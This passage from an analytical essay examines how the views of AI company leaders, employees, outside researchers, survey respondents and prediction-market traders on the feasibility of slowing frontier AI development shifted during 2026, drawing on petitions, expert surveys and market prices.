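Pachocki, one of the few company leaders to have made a prediction, wrote in his September essay, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic since then are consistent with this, though two companies are too few to make slowdowns commonplace. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, found it striking that the industry was reaching a consensus on a research slowdown "even at its heights". Sloan responded "Oof" to Pachocki's further call for governments to make international coordination a top priority.

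Other leaders' views have changed less. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that a somewhat slower pace would be better if companies and countries could coordinate it. Musk's stated opinion has barely changed in three years. He signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023 and told Amodei in September 2026 that he was "right". But he announced his own AI company less than four months after signing, and has since built it into a frontier developer. Leaders' statements about the right speed for AI are thus a poor guide to what their companies will do.

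### Employees of the companies

The 1,386 employees who signed the July statement asked for tools to slow AI down. According to The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI's Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, compared the request to preparing for a storm that has a 50% chance of coming. Some employees may have signed even though they expect never to use the tools or doubt that governments will produce any.

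The comments signers added to *Pacing the Frontier* are more informative, because some describe a change of mind. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan had been surprised every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests showing that AI agents could now find and exploit flaws in real software. All of them wrote before the Accord and OpenAI's announcement of its first pause, so neither can have influenced them.

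Nobody knows how common these opinions are among AI workers, because the signers chose themselves. People who didn't sign may still agree. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an August blog post, was written by someone who was "categorically in favor" but had been on vacation while the petition circulated. It argues that rapid change would strain a fragile society, and that competition and debt were driving the companies to rush. Some critics inside the industry, including at Google DeepMind, accused the signers of virtue signalling, according to The AI Daily Brief.

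The statement also claimed that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that experts agreed. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some of their training, so short delays by a single company were evidently easier than many people had assumed. But the experts doubted that a company could slow down credibly and for long, and delays of a few weeks are too short to prove them wrong.

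### Researchers and critics outside the companies

Some well-known researchers had changed their minds before any of the recent measures. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, saying that China would not stop if America did and that compliance would be hard to verify. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, as did Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. This suggests he had become more willing to support a ban, though he may still have doubted that anyone could enforce it.

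Axios reported on July 9 that the AI Futures Project thought nobody could prevent superintelligence altogether, but that people could delay it until the world was ready. The group held this view before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach or any company announced a pause, so it was not a response to the later measures.

Committed opponents and supporters of a slowdown mostly kept their positions. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who had opposed the 2023 proposals for an AI pause, called it outrageous for America's two leading labs to ask the government to promote global limits. He thought such limits would weaken the United States without restraining China. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, considered the employees' statement decent by 2024 standards but "a far cry from real candor".

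John Strand, the security specialist who doubted that one country's limits could last, came to take the danger of AI more seriously but still doubted that anyone could limit it. Until the weekend of Amodei's September essay, he had leaned towards thinking that calls for a slowdown were "purely performative". He then decided that the companies' sincerity hardly mattered, because both the United States and China had enormous incentives to continue. He compared the moment to 1950, when the physicist Leo Szilard showed where nuclear technology might lead by describing a cobalt bomb that could make the Earth uninhabitable.

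Häggström, who had wanted a halt all along, became more doubtful about how much Anthropic was willing to do when it announced its 14-day waiting period. He decided that he had given Amodei's September plan too much credit.

### What surveys asked

Three expert surveys from the spring and early summer of 2026 are relevant, though none asked directly whether frontier AI could be slowed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated when a government would restrict an AI release. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey of foreign policy specialists by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), reports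 a survey of national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported that work.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | May 19 to June 10 | AI experts and superforecasters | When will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds? | 50% chance by 2030 (median of each group) |
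| Brandt and Segal | April 30 to June 16 | 362 people, 237 of whom answered every section | How coherent will international AI governance be by 2035? | Median of 29 out of 100 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April 30 to July 15 | 111 people, 87% with US government experience | How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2050, and how much risk is acceptable? | 61% of the 56 who gave concrete answers to both put the risk at or above their limit |

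The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the chance that a government would restrict the release of an AI model, which is a much smaller step than slowing development. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected one early pointed to the European Union's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected one late argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as a restriction on release because Anthropic had already released them.

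The same experts thought faster progress was more dangerous. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI advances rapidly until 2030, and 1% if it advances slowly. A catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. These forecasts give some support to slowing AI down, but the institute had not yet asked about AI's benefits, and the experts compared two scenarios rather than judging a policy.

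Respondents to CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* doubted that countries would govern AI together. More than 80% gave a score below 50 on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries followed common rules with ways to enforce them. A plurality thought a deal between the United States and China would be the most likely source of any binding multilateral agreement, but this does not mean they expected such a deal. CFR also asked how likely a binding frontier AI treaty with verification was by 2035, which is closer to the question of feasibility, but Brandt and Segal's written summary does not give the answers. The respondents were a narrow group. Of those who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

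*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, announced that a majority of national security experts saw the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above their tolerance. That majority was 61% of 56 people, or 34 of the survey's 111 respondents (about 31%). Many of the other respondents had given no definite answer to at least one of the two questions about risk and tolerance. Nine of the 34 had put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it. According to the report's foreword, respondents preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned towards caution, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that respondents had little confidence that institutions could deliver the guardrails they wanted.

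In the autumn of 2023, AI researchers were divided over how fast AI should progress. A research group surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked some of them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Nobody appears to have repeated the question since the summer of 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce polled antitrust experts in November, but its poll was about the law on cooperation between companies.

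### What traders expected

Prediction markets let people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price gives a rough probability. The wording of their questions about AI pauses varied widely.

In early 2025, traders in the play-money market *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 4% chance of such an announcement before 2026. A pause of any length would have counted, but a company had to stop all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons.

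A Kalshi market that opened in December 2024 set an easier condition. Under its terms, it would pay out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind paused development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons before 2027. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of 13% in June 2026. OpenAI's August pause appears to meet these terms, so an event traders had thought unlikely probably happened within about two months. But the market was small, with about $27,000 of trading by early 2026 according to Longterm Wiki, and traders complained that they could not tell a pause from an ordinary safety delay.

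By October traders had become much more willing to bet on a pause. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price on October 10, eleven days after the Accord was signed. The earlier 13% was for a pause by any of four companies in the second half of the year, which spread evenly is a little over 2% a month. The markets used different rules, so the exact increase means little, but the direction is clear. Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, a month after the Polymarket deadline.

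These prices concern pauses by single companies, which might last only days. They do not measure the probability of a binding limit or an agreement between the United States and China, and the October price does not reflect traders' reaction to the November announcements.

### What changed people's minds

Progress in AI had begun to change expert opinion well before August. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed between April 20 and May 11 expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected the previous summer. Several of the national security practitioners also said they had shortened their timelines in recent months.

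The summer's accidents probably added to this. Altman said they had influenced his own view, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili said she was sure they would have influenced her survey if they had happened before it closed. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has checked with the respondents. More than 70% of CFR's respondents had said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, though they might not consider the Hugging Face breach serious enough.

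The measures have had the least visible effect on expert opinion. None of the leaders or researchers discussed here has named the Accord or a company's delay as the reason for thinking a slowdown more feasible. The rise in market prices is the best sign of such an effect, but it also followed Amodei's essay, OpenAI's two pauses and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

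The Forecasting Research Institute could learn more by asking the same panel its question about restrictions again. A higher estimate would be good evidence that the experts had changed their minds. But the June order against Anthropic's models, the July breach, the August pause and the September Accord all came within four months, so the panel's written reasons would be more useful than the new estimate for working out which of these events mattered.
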